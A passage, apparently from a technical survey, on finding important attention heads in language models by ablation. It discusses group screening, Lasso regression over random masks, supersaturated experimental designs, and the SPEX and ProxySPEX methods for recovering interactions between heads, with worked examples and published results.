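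Both methods assume that a block's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. Both did better than testing components in random order, but attribution patching did better still. It uses gradients to estimate every component's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass, and the researcher then tests the highest-ranked components directly. Kramár and colleagues still recommend trying Blocks for coarse components, such as whole layers at each token position, where they trust gradients less and direct tests may take too much compute. They recommend this only for a single pair of prompts, because the compute Blocks needs rises in proportion to the number of pairs.

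The comparison provides little evidence about redundancy, because its target was the effect of replacing each component alone. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may miss important components because of self-repair.

Xu and Wang use blocks differently in their 2026 work. They form the blocks from properties of the model and then report the damage from ablating a whole block.

### A community of thirty heads

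One of the five communities in GPT-2 small has 30 heads, including the model's five strongest induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Wang tested this ability with prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. The model predicts the second half far better than the first, and the difference in loss, called the induction gain, measures how well it copies.

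Wang mean-ablated the community and several parts of it.

| Heads ablated | Number of heads | Induction gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Ablating random sets of 30 heads, matched by layer, reduced copying by a median of only 1.9%, so the community as a whole clearly matters for copying. How the effects of its parts combine depends on how the community is divided.

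Ablating the five induction heads destroys 60.8%, and ablating the other 25 heads destroys 72.9%. These add up to 133.7%, well over the 94.7% destroyed by ablating all 30. A serial pair behaves this way, and there is good reason to expect one here because induction heads depend on earlier heads that attend to the previous token, such as head 4.11. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found that ablating either kind of head in Pythia 1B removed nearly all of the ability on a similar task. Ablating three induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, and ablating eight other heads that attend to the previous token lowered it to zero.

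The total of 133.7% is not proof of a serial arrangement, however, because a floor on performance can produce the same pattern.

Dividing the 25 heads again gives the opposite pattern. Ablating head 4.11 destroys 1.9% and ablating the other 24 destroys 13.5%, but ablating all 25 destroys 72.9%, 57.5 points more than the sum. This looks like redundancy, and the floor cannot explain it, because a floor makes joint damage smaller. It is also a real case of the split-block failure, because a screen with head 4.11 in one block and the other 24 in another would probably have discarded both. Ablating one of the random sets matched to the 24 heads destroyed 36.1%, more than ablating the 24 heads did.

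Wang writes that ablating the whole community does far more damage than ablating its parts, and takes this as a sign of redundancy. That is true of the three-way division, where the damage from the parts adds up to 76.2%, but not of the division into five and 25. Saying that a block does more or less damage than the sum of its parts therefore means little without specifying how the block was divided.

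The effect of ablating each part of the community varies by model. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7% of the gain, while ablating the other 42 heads in their community removed 75.4% and ablating the whole community removed 93.4%. Someone who ablated only those five would have concluded that they hardly mattered. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets as large as the community removed 63.5% of the gain even when the sets contained none of its heads, so Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

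### Eleven induction heads in Pythia 410M

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reverses the order of group screening. It first examines each head's attention pattern individually, then ablates the selected heads as a block. In Pythia 410M, 11 of the 384 heads gave the token an induction head should copy at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were spread uniformly.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 2,000 |
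|---|---|---|
| none | 3.7% | 74 |
| 3, from an earlier attempt | 0.85% | 17 |
| 8, with at least 100 times the uniform level | 0.10% | 2 |
| 11, with at least 50 times the uniform level | 0.0% | 0 |

An earlier attempt that ablated six heads, chosen by a general measure of specialization, lowered accuracy only to 2.1%. The paper concludes that induction in this model is spread over more heads than its earlier attempts had targeted. Ablating the larger blocks does remove what little ability the model had on this test, but this doesn't show that all 11 heads contribute. Only 17 correct answers remain after three heads are ablated, so ablating more can lower accuracy only slightly. The author also chose the cutoff of 50 on this model because ablating every head above it brought accuracy to zero, so the zero in the last row is not an independent test of the cutoff.

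Grouping heads by function can separate heads that matter for the same task. Head 11.14 attends mainly to the first token of the text, so a researcher who sorted heads by their strongest pattern would have put it in a different block from the induction heads. But ablating it alone halved the model's accuracy on induction. The screen found this head only because it scored every head for induction, regardless of what else each head did.

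Blocks of this size also need several random controls. For Pythia 1B, the paper ablated nine random sets of heads, matched by layer to an 11-head induction block. The intact model's accuracy was 4.05%, and accuracy after ablation ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, so one random block cut accuracy by about 84% and another raised it almost ninefold. Two-stage screening and sequential bifurcation both assume that removing heads never helps, and that assumption is badly wrong, at least in this model.

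## Random masks over a thousand heads

The first stage of group screening cannot separate the effects of heads within a group. If the groups overlap, each head appears in several groups alongside different heads, and a regression can estimate which heads account for the damage. Bair and colleagues did this on six Llama and Qwen models with between 512 and 1,920 heads. They used only 100 to 400 masks, each of which ablated a small random set of heads.

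### From masks to a ranking

For each mask, Bair and colleagues set the chosen heads to zero and measured accuracy, usually on 100 problems from the task. They then fitted a model in which accuracy is a constant plus one coefficient for every ablated head. With M masks, the coefficients x minimize

(1/2M) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ |xⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the accuracy under mask i, β₀ is the constant, and Φᵢⱼ is 1 if mask i ablates head j and 0 otherwise. The first term measures how badly the regression fits. The second penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which makes most of them exactly zero. Statisticians call this regression the Lasso, and engineers use the term compressed sensing for recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. Bair and colleagues set λ to 0.01, took the five heads with the most negative coefficients, ablated them together and tested the model on the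 full dataset.

Their appendix lists the share of heads ablated for each model and task, which is always 1%, 2% or 5%. For GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they used 100 masks at 2% on Llama 3.1 8B. Each mask therefore ablated about 20 of the 1,024 heads, and each head was ablated in about two of the 100 runs.

They chose these settings by trial. They advise trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of the three shares and keeping the setting whose top five heads do the most damage when ablated. Running all nine combinations from scratch takes 1,800 runs, more than the 1,025 for one-at-a-time ablation. Reusing masks between settings with the same share would halve that, but the advertised figure of 100 runs applies only to a researcher who already knows a good setting.

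Each mask has to ablate only a small share of the heads, because accuracy can't fall much further once it is near zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating either of two heads in the second layer, L1H29 or L1H31, cuts accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5% to about 1%. (L is the layer and H the head, both counted from zero.) A run without one of these heads therefore provides almost no information about the other heads in its mask. If each mask ablates 2% of the heads, about 4% of masks include at least one of the two. This rises to 19% of masks at a share of 10%, and 75% at a share of 50%. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads because losing them damages many tasks, and filter such heads out before reporting task-specific heads.

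### How the Lasso separates heads

In a constructed example with 100 masks, each head is ablated in exactly two runs, and only head A matters. Masks 7 and 31 ablate A, and accuracy drops 40 points in both runs. Head B has no effect, but it is ablated by masks 7 and 52. The average drop is (40 + 0)/2 = 20 points in B's two runs and 0.4 points in the other 98, so a simple comparison makes B look about half as important as A. If the masks are random, about 40 heads with no effect share exactly one mask with A, and they all look about half as important as A for the same reason.

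The Lasso assigns the damage to A. A coefficient of 40 points for A explains both damaged runs, with a penalty of 40λ. Without A, the model would need two coefficients of 40, one for a head from mask 7 and one for a head from mask 31. That would double the penalty, and the model would wrongly predict damage in each head's other run.

However, the Lasso can't separate two heads that are missing in the same two runs. Their columns are identical, as in group screening, so any division of the 40 points between them fits equally well and has the same penalty. There are 523,776 pairs of heads and 4,950 ways to choose two masks out of 100, so about 106 pairs would have identical columns by chance.

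With 100 masks that each remove 1% of the heads, which Bair and colleagues give as a reasonable lower bound, each head is missing in only one run. The masks are then separate blocks of about ten heads, and the design is the first stage of group screening.

Bair and colleagues compared two ways to draw the masks. Bernoulli masks ablate each head independently with a fixed probability. With 100 such masks at 2%, about 13% of the heads, or 136 of 1,024, are never ablated, so their effects can't be estimated. Stratified masks ablate every head about equally often. Bair and colleagues found stratified masks more stable, and a likely reason is that Bernoulli masks miss some heads.

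### Fewer runs than heads

Experimenters used designs like this long before language models existed. A supersaturated design has fewer runs than quantities to estimate (the average and each main effect), so the data cannot determine all the main effects. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, trace the idea to a discussion of random balance designs. *Summary of effect aliasing structure (SEAS)* (2017) dates that discussion to 1959. In 1962, Booth and Cox published the first systematic method for constructing supersaturated designs, a computer search for designs whose columns were as nearly uncorrelated as possible. Research then stopped until Lin and Wu independently revived it in 1993.

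Lin's method takes half of a larger design. For example, head L is kept in five runs of the 12-run Plackett–Burman design, plus the intact model. Taking these six runs and dropping L's column gives a design for ten heads. The table shows the damage for a constructed circuit in which A and E each contribute 4 logits, their effects add and no other head has any effect.

| Heads ablated | Damage |
|---|---|
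| A, B, D, E, F, K | 8 |
| A, C, D, F, G, H | 4 |
| B, D, E, G, H, J | 4 |
| C, E, F, H, J, K | 4 |
| A, B, C, G, J, K | 4 |
| none | 0 |

In the full 12-run design, each head's estimate contained a third of many pair interactions. In the half design, it also contains plus or minus a third of every other head's main effect. As a result, heads A, B, D, E, F and K all have an estimate of 2.67, although four of them are idle. Even without interactions, two other additive circuits, one made of B and F and the other of D and K, produce exactly the same damages as the true one. The Lasso penalty is also the same for all three circuits, so Lasso can't distinguish them.

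If only A mattered, its estimate would be 4, the idle heads' estimates would be 1.33 or −1.33, and A would be easy to identify. Supersaturated designs therefore depend heavily on effect sparsity. Woods and Lewis report that these designs have been controversial, but that simulations support them when few factors are active and those factors have large main effects. They call false positives like B, D, F and K "amalgamation", and they call it "cancellation" when aliasing hides a factor that matters.

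According to compressed sensing theory, if damage is exactly linear and only k of N heads matter, about k·log(N/k) masks are enough to find them, up to a constant factor. For five heads out of 1,024, this expression is about 27. Bair and colleagues cite the theory only as informal motivation, because damage from ablation is not exactly linear.

The Lasso is now a common way to analyze supersaturated experiments. According to *An Optimal Design Framework for Lasso Sign Recovery* (2023), recent work recommends penalized regression on a model with main effects only. The results depend on how the analyst sets the penalty. In simulations for *The use of cross validation in the analysis of designed experiments* (2025), a Lasso tuned by ordinary cross-validation missed the most real effects. Tuning by leaving out one run at a time found the most, but also gave the most false positives. Detection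 was worst in the most extreme design, which had 26 factors in 12 runs, or about two factors per run. The 100 masks for Llama 3.1 8B have about ten heads per run.

Bair and colleagues avoid a cutoff by always taking the top five heads. They consider five an overestimate that allows for noise in the search, so some of these heads may well have no effect.

### What the masks found

Ablating the five heads identified from 100 stratified masks lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K by an average of 40.6 points over three random seeds. Its average over four general benchmarks of common sense, reading and knowledge fell by 1.0 point. Across the six models, the loss on GSM8K ranged from 22.8 points in Llama 3.2 1B to 60.5 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the general average fell by at most 1.3 points.

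For the other tasks (writing code, swearing and rhyming), the general average fell by up to 3.7 points, but some individual test scores fell further. When Bair and colleagues ablated the coding heads of Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 80.4% to 71.3%.

They also compared random masks with greedy search on Llama 3.1 8B. Full greedy search is the five-round search described earlier, and one-shot greedy search takes the top five heads from the first round. The table shows the damage from masking the top five heads. Damage is measured in percentage points for mathematics (GSM8K), code (MBPP) and rhyming, and as the percentage fall in swear words for swearing.

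| Task | Full greedy, 5,120 runs | One-shot greedy, 1,024 runs | Bernoulli masks | Stratified masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 39.5 (200 runs) | 48.4 (100 runs) |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.4 (200 runs) | 16.0 (200 runs) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (400 runs) | 85.4 (200 runs) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 28.3 (100 runs) | 34.5 (100 runs) |

Stratified masks come close to full greedy search on swearing and roughly match one-shot search on mathematics and code, but they do much worse than both searches on rhyming. The 48.4 for mathematics looks lucky, since the average over three seeds was 40.6 with a standard deviation of 6.8. More masks helped, and average damage was 44.1 points with 200 masks and 52.4 with 300.

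The list of heads is less stable than the damage. On GSM8K, Bair and colleagues measured recall, the share of the one-shot search's top heads that also ranked at the top with the random masks.

| Masks | Top 2 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Random guessing would give an agreement of about 0.005 for the top five heads, so the masks clearly pick up some signal. But with 100 masks, fewer than two of the five heads agree on average. Bair and colleagues explain that only two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for most of the damage (35 points). The order of the weaker heads depends largely on noise.

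Their published lists for Llama 3.1 8B support this explanation. The four methods agree on only two heads for mathematics, L16H21 and L15H13, and one head each for code, swearing and rhyming. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the top one or two heads than for the other three or four.

Earlier work on arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues gives independent evidence for the two mathematics heads. It found that L16H21 usually attends to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second. Since a calculation needs both numbers, one would expect the heads to behave like a serial pair, and the published figures suggest that they do. Ablating the top-ranked head from the random masks, apparently L15H13, lowered performance by 28.1 points. L16H21 ranks first on the one-shot list, which suggests that ablating it alone does about as much damage. If the two effects added, ablating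 both would reduce performance by about 56 points rather than 35. This comparison is rough, because the one-shot ranking comes from a sample of 100 problems.

### What the regression estimates

Random masks make a serial pair easy to detect but almost never reveal a redundant one. To see why, suppose each mask ablates each head independently with probability p, and write damage in the 0/1 coding, where β_a is the effect of ablating head A alone, β_ab is the coefficient for the pair A and B, and so on.

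Masks that ablate A and masks that keep it then have the same mix of other missing heads on average. With many masks and no penalty, the regression coefficient for A is the average damage with A ablated minus the average damage with A kept. The pair coefficient β_ab adds to the damage only when B is also missing, which happens in a share p of the masks that ablate A. A triple needs two more missing heads, which happens in a share p². Therefore

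estimate for A = β_a + p · Σ β_ab + p² · Σ β_abc + …

where the sums run over all pairs and triples that include A.

A redundant pair has β_a = 0 and β_ab = d, so each head's estimate is p·d. A serial pair has β_a = d and β_ab = −d, so each head's estimate is (1 − p)·d. The table shows the formula's values for the circuits constructed earlier, again with d = 4 logits.

| Circuit | Formula | p = 0.02 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
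|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair | p·d | 0.08 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Three redundant heads | p²·d | 0.002 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Serial pair | (1 − p)·d | 3.92 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Cancelling pair | (1 − 2p)·d | 3.84 | 3.6 | 0 |

At p = 0.5, the estimates are the main effects of a balanced design, so heads in redundant and serial pairs get the same estimate. As p approaches 0, the estimates approach the one-at-a-time effects. At p = 0.05, the estimate for a head in a serial pair is 19 times as large as for a head in a redundant pair, even though ablating both heads does the same damage in either pair. Masks that ablate few heads therefore give nearly the same results as one-at-a-time ablation and also tend to miss redundant heads.

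The Lasso penalty makes redundant heads even harder to find. When columns are uncorrelated, it shrinks every coefficient toward zero by λ/(p(1 − p)), which is 0.51 for λ = 0.01 and p = 0.02. If the regression uses accuracy in percentage points and removing both heads of a redundant pair lowers accuracy by 40 points, the estimate for each head would be 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points before shrinkage and about 0.3 after.

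With only 100 masks, even that figure is an average over possible designs. If each head is missing in two runs, the chance that some run ablates both heads of a given pair is 4%. When that happens, a simple comparison of averages gives an estimate of about 20 points to both heads and to the 18 or so others in the same mask. In the other 96% of designs, the pair does no damage in any run.

### The case for assuming additivity

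Bair and colleagues assume that, close to the intact model, single-head effects outweigh interactions and a linear model can approximate the influence of the few heads that matter most. They do not claim that heads have additive effects in general. Their regression treats interactions as noise. The formula for the estimates supports this treatment, because when 2% of heads are masked, each pair interaction enters a head's estimate at a fiftieth of its size. However, each head has 1,023 possible partners, so many small interactions of the same sign could still add up.

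They also test the result without assuming additivity, by ablating the five heads together and measuring the damage on the full dataset. The claim that the set matters therefore holds even if the regression is wrong about individual heads. Ablating the heads they found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. Ablating five random heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 6.0 points on average. Mean ablation of the selected heads did about as much damage as zero ablation. They argue that finding such heads doesn't require modeling interactions, as the rival method ProxySPEX does.

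That argument is convincing for a few heads when masking any one of them alone does a lot of damage. It doesn't show that the model has no redundant heads, because a redundant pair would have been very unlikely to enter the top five.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) give more general evidence for additivity in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They randomly ablated components of image models and fitted one linear regression per image. The components were convolution filters or rows of weight matrices rather than attention heads.

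| Model | Components | Runs | Ablation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% |
| Vision Transformer | 82,944 | 200,000 | 5% |

Each experiment had more runs than components, so the designs were not supersaturated and ordinary least squares was enough. Shah and colleagues accept that a linear model clearly misdescribes how these networks compute, but found that it still predicts well. On new random masks, the average correlation between predicted and measured outputs was 0.74 for ResNet-18 and 0.65 for ResNet-50. Predictions that added up one-at-a-time effects reached 0.34 for ResNet-50. They also applied the method to the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2 and describe the results as predictive.

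The ResNet-50 comparison is a good argument for random masks. Estimates averaged over many combinations of other removed components predicted the effects of joint ablations much better than single ablations did. However, a correlation of 0.74 accounts for only about 55% of the variation, and interactions could account for much of the rest.

The test masks also had the same low ablation share, so they rarely ablate both members of a pair. At a share of 5%, both heads of a redundant pair are ablated in one run in 400, and the pair adds about a nineteenth as much variance in damage as a single head with the same d. A linear model that ignored the pair would therefore predict the damage from new masks of this kind almost as well as the true model. For ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 as the share in the test masks rose from 10% to 15%. Larger shares give interactions more weight,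 which may explain part of this decline.

### Most pairs are never ablated together

If a mask ablates each head independently with probability p, it ablates a given pair with probability p², so M masks ablate that pair about M·p² times. If each mask ablates exactly m of N heads, the average is M·m(m − 1)/(N(N − 1)). The counts below are calculated from published mask sizes, and the papers don't report them. These papers include Quirke's *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) and Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026).

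| Experiment | Masks | Ablated per mask | Average runs per pair | Pairs never ablated together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bair and colleagues, mathematics | 100 | 2% | 0.04 | 96% |
| Bair and colleagues, rhyming | 100 | 5% | 0.25 | 78% |
| Quirke, main pass | 256 | 32 of 1,024 | 0.24 | 78% |
| Quirke, follow-up | 1,024 | 8 of 1,024 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Chen and colleagues | 200 | 5% | 0.50 | 61% |

The rows for Bair and colleagues are for Llama 3.1 8B. Every experiment in the table leaves most pairs of heads untested, so failing to find a redundant pair is not evidence that the heads act independently.

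A single joint ablation is not enough either, because a mask of 20 heads contains 190 pairs, any of which could have caused the damage. To ablate each pair together in ten runs on average, a researcher would need 25,000 masks if each removed 2% of the heads, or 4,000 if each removed 5%. At 50%, only 40 masks would be enough, but nearly all of them would probably reduce the model to floor performance, leaving little to measure.

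Random masks may have missed the contribution of one head in Llama 3.1 8B, L18H18. Full greedy search listed it third, after L16H21 and L15H13, for both GSM8K and the separate arithmetic test. Neither one-shot search nor random masks placed it in the top five for either test. This pattern would appear if L18H18 takes over part of the work when the other two heads are ablated. Noise could also produce it, but is less likely to raise the same head on both tests. In the related Llama 3 8B, Quirke found that ablating L18H18 alone slightly harmed arithmetic, so at least in that model it does some of this work even when the other two heads are intact. Ablating the three heads in all eight combinations would show whether L18H18 compensates for the other two.

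### Where the strong heads stand out

Quirke looked for heads specific to arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates, times and factual recall in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. He ablated heads directly, then used random masks as a check. The response was the log-probability of the correct answer rather than accuracy.

The main pass used 256 masks that each ablated 32 heads. To find the heads responsible for the damage, Quirke used orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects the head whose column best matches the damage not yet explained, refits the model with all the heads selected, and repeats until it has 20 heads. Because ablating 32 heads can disrupt a model broadly, he also ran 1,024 masks of eight heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, both designs ablate each head about eight times. The smaller masks do less background damage, but they reduce the average number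 of runs that ablate both heads in a given pair from 0.24 to 0.05.

The random masks recovered the main arithmetic head in Qwen and the top digit head in Llama, but not all of the top-five sets. In Qwen, ablating the main arithmetic head alone lowers the log-probability by 0.258, while none of the other four selected heads has an effect above 0.05. In Llama, the five digit heads have effects between 0.095 and 0.177, which are similar enough that modest noise can change which heads rank highest. Failing to recover a top-five set is therefore weak evidence against it, and recovering its strongest head is also weak evidence for the other four. Quirke also ran every subset of each selected five, which tests their interactions directly.

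### A ranking without a claim of independence

Chen and colleagues adapted Bair and colleagues' method to study how one copy of a model can pass information to another. One copy of Qwen3-4B reads a question and passes on its cache (the keys and values its heads computed). The second copy uses the cache to answer. To find which parts of the cache matter, Chen and colleagues ran 200 masks that each ablated about 5% of the first copy's 1,152 heads, and fitted a Lasso to the accuracy of the answers.

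They describe the additive model as "a ranking heuristic, not an assumption that attention heads act independently". They add that 200 measurements cannot reliably determine 1,152 coefficients. Many of the lower coefficients are at or near zero, so tie-breaking can affect which parts of the cache they keep.

In this model, each set of four heads shares one set of keys and values, so they ranked the 288 groups by the sum of their four heads' coefficients. They kept only the highest-ranked groups in the cache and set the rest to zero. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when the second copy could also see the question.

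| Groups kept | Chosen by ranking | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| 50 | 87.6% | 60.5% |
| all 288 | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The ranking is clearly better than chance with 50 groups, so the coefficients are informative even though the design is supersaturated. With ten groups, the ranking makes no difference, probably because the second copy can answer from the question itself.

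The random selections also show why assuming additivity is risky here. Keeping 50 random groups instead of ten lowered accuracy by 28 points, yet keeping all 288 gave the best result. If each group made a fixed contribution, the average accuracy of random selections would change linearly with the number of groups kept, so it could not fall and then rise. Chen and colleagues take the irregular results as a sign of possible interactions. The test conditions differ greatly from those of the original masks, which ablated about 5% of the heads, whereas keeping 50 of 288 groups removes 83% of the cache.

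## Recovering interactions from aliased measurements: SPEX and ProxySPEX

The Lasso gives each head a single coefficient and treats interactions as noise, while two related methods, SPEX and ProxySPEX, also estimate interactions. A group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, designed them to find which combinations of words or image patches drive a model's output, but they also work for attention heads. SPEX aliases effects on purpose and then works out which ones matter, whereas in an ordinary fractional design aliasing is an unwanted side effect of using fewer runs.

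### Fourier coefficients and factorial effects

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write a model's output under mask m as a sum over all subsets T of its features:

f(m) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^(number of features in T that m keeps)

They call F(T) the Fourier coefficient of T. Each removed feature contributes a factor of +1 and each kept feature a factor of −1, so this is the same −1/+1 coding. For the redundant pair, damage = 1 + A + B + AB, so the constant, A, B and AB all have Fourier coefficients of 1. Apart from the constant, each factorial effect is twice the matching coefficient. If the response is performance instead of damage, these coefficients change sign.

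Some of the same researchers had earlier built a search method on the 0/1 coding. Kang and colleagues report that this method fails in practice because the coding amplifies noise. Converting an interaction of r heads from the −1/+1 coding to the 0/1 coding means summing the coefficients of every subset that contains those heads, with appropriate signs, and multiplying by 2^r, so small errors in many coefficients can become a large error in one.

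### Sorting the coefficients into groups

SPEX first draws b random sets of heads, including each head in each set with probability 1/2. The first run ablates every head. Each of the other runs takes a different combination of the b sets and switches the heads in each chosen set between ablated and active, so a head in two of the chosen sets switches twice and is ablated again. Covering every combination takes 2^b runs.

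These runs form a regular fraction with random generators, so the coefficients fall into 2^b alias groups. Two interactions share a group if, for each of the b sets, both have an odd number of heads in it or both have an even number. As in the seven-head design, the data give only the sum of the coefficients in each group.

With 100 heads and b = 8, each of the 256 groups contains about 5 × 10^27 coefficients. A textbook design is meant to keep main effects and pair interactions in separate groups. SPEX ignores the order of the effects and relies on the coefficients being sparse enough that most groups contain at most one large one. Kang and colleagues call a large coefficient that is alone in its group a singleton.

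If 100 large coefficients fall into 256 groups at random, each has a 68% chance of being the only large one in its group. SPEX uses three independent draws of the random sets, so the chance that a coefficient shares its group with another large one in all three is about 3%.

### Identifying the large coefficient

SPEX identifies which coefficient produces a group's sum by running the fraction again with some heads reversed in every run. Reversing head A changes the sign of every coefficient that involves A and does not affect the others. If the group has one large coefficient, the sum stays the same size, and its sign changes only if that coefficient involves A.

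In a constructed example, A and B are the cancelling pair from earlier. Removing exactly one of them does 4 logits of damage, and C independently contributes 2 logits. The researcher doesn't know that damage = 3 + C − 2AB.

The first fraction has two runs, one that ablates all three heads and one that ablates none. Half the sum of their damages gives the total for the even group (the constant and the pairs), and half their difference gives the total for the odd group (the single heads and ABC). The other rows repeat the two runs with one head's setting reversed.

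| Head reversed | Heads ablated in the two runs | Damages | Even group | Odd group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C / none | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | B, C / A | 6, 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B | A, C / B | 6, 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | A, B / C | 0, 2 | 1 | −1 |

The odd group always has size 1 and changes sign only when C is reversed, which suggests a single coefficient of 1 for C. The even group changes from 1 to 5, so it must contain more than one large coefficient.

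The second fraction uses two runs that differ only in head A, so it sorts the coefficients by whether they involve A.

| Head reversed | Heads ablated in the two runs | Damages | Terms without A | Terms with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C / B, C | 2, 6 | 4 | −2 |
| A | B, C / A, B, C | 6, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | A, C / C | 6, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | A, B / B | 0, 4 | 2 | −2 |

The terms with A always add up to 2 or −2, and the sign changes when either A or B is reversed. This identifies AB, with a coefficient of −2.

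SPEX then subtracts each coefficient it has found from every group that contains that coefficient. In the even group of the first fraction, AB contributes −2, 2, 2 and −2 to the four rows. Subtracting these leaves 3 in every row, which is the constant. In a larger problem, each subtraction may leave another coefficient alone in its group, so the algorithm repeats these steps until it finds no new coefficients.

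Three heads have only eight masks, and the first table uses all of them, so the example saves no runs. It does show that SPEX can find an interaction between two heads that have no main effects. A search that relies on heredity would not have tested that interaction.

### The number of runs

With 100 heads, reversing each one in turn would take 101 copies of every fraction. SPEX instead reverses sets of heads, and each set's result shows whether the interaction has an odd or even number of heads in that set. It chooses the sets with a BCH code, which is an error-correcting code. The code can identify an interaction if the number of its heads plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues set t to 5 because most of the interactions they found involved fewer than five features.

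For 93 to 215 features, this takes 41 copies of each fraction, so three fractions of 256 runs need 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. Using 64 groups instead of 256 reduces the total to 7,872, but large coefficients then share groups more often. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 20,000 runs for 100 features and interactions among up to five of them.

The table compares SPEX with the smallest possible resolution V design, which estimates every main effect and every pair interaction.

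| Heads | SPEX, 64 groups | SPEX, 256 groups | Resolution V minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 7,872 | 31,488 | 4,657 |
| 144 | 7,872 | 31,488 | 10,441 |
| 1,024 | 10,752 | 43,008 | 524,801 |

For a shortlist of 96 heads, SPEX needs more runs than a resolution V design if only pairwise interactions matter. It is more useful when there are many heads, because the number of runs it needs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of heads. It can also find interactions of three, four or five heads, which a resolution V design assumes are negligible.

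### When sparsity fails

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the coefficients aren't sparse, as with large sets of redundant heads. Ten redundant heads have 1,024 equal coefficients, which is four times the number of groups. The code also can't identify the 386 of these coefficients that involve more than five heads.

SPEX chooses its ablation sets at random, so a typical run also ablates about half the heads. On a whole model, this causes the same floor problem as a balanced design, and the floor creates interactions that make the coefficients less sparse.

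The published tests of SPEX used words, sentences and image patches instead of heads. On 10,000 new random masks per input, SPEX explained 82% of the variation in a sentiment model's output for film reviews of 128 to 255 words, compared with 63% for the best additive methods. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, SPEX explained 63% for inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, compared with 53% for the best additive methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) credits SPEX for needing no access to a model's internals, but notes that its tests cover only a handful of datasets.

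In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a direct check of an interaction. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered an altered version of the trolley problem correctly only 8% of the time. Scoring words individually identified the two uses of "trolley" as the source of the errors, but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the model almost never made the mistake.

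### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

ProxySPEX predicts as accurately as SPEX on the inputs tested, with about a tenth as many runs. It draws masks uniformly at random instead of using structured fractions, so each feature has a 50% chance of removal. It then fits a proxy for the model that takes less compute to run, and extracts the interactions from that proxy.

The proxy is a set of gradient boosted trees. A decision tree predicts damage by checking one condition at a time, such as whether head A is ablated. Boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that remain. Butler and colleagues consider between 500 and 5,000 trees and choose the settings by cross-validation.

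The method calculates each tree's exact Fourier coefficients from the bottom up. Where a tree splits on head A, the coefficients for terms without A are the averages of the two branches' coefficients. The coefficients for terms with A are half the difference between the coefficients in the branch with A ablated and those in the branch with A kept.

One small tree is enough to represent the redundant pair with d = 4. It first splits on A and predicts 0 if A is intact. If A is missing, it splits on B, predicting 4 if B is also missing and 0 if B is intact, which is 2 + 2B. The average of the two A branches is 1 + B. Half their difference is also 1 + B, and multiplying this by A gives A + AB. Adding the average gives 1 + A + B + AB, the correct equation.

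Summing the coefficients of all the trees gives the full proxy. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and can refit them to the original data if this improves the cross-validation score. In two tests on text and images, about 200 coefficients predicted as well as the full set.

### The reliance on hierarchy

Tree fitting is greedy, so each split is the one that reduces the error most. This works well for the redundant pair because each head has a main effect of 2 when half the heads are missing. Once a tree has split on A, the effect of B is easy to detect. For the cancelling pair, splitting on A or B alone doesn't reduce the error on average, so a tree is no more likely to split on either of them than on an idle head.

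ProxySPEX therefore depends on what Butler and colleagues call hierarchy, a pattern in which large interactions come with large coefficients for smaller subsets of the same features. Hierarchy resembles heredity in the −1/+1 coding. The trees did poorly in one of their simulations, where the function was a sum of ten five-feature interactions with no lower-order terms.

The ProxySPEX paper tests for hierarchy by listing the interactions with the largest coefficients for an input, removing one feature at a time from each, and calculating how often the smaller interaction is also on the list. The average was above 80% for 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. The test isn't circular, because the coefficients came from SPEX, which doesn't assume hierarchy.

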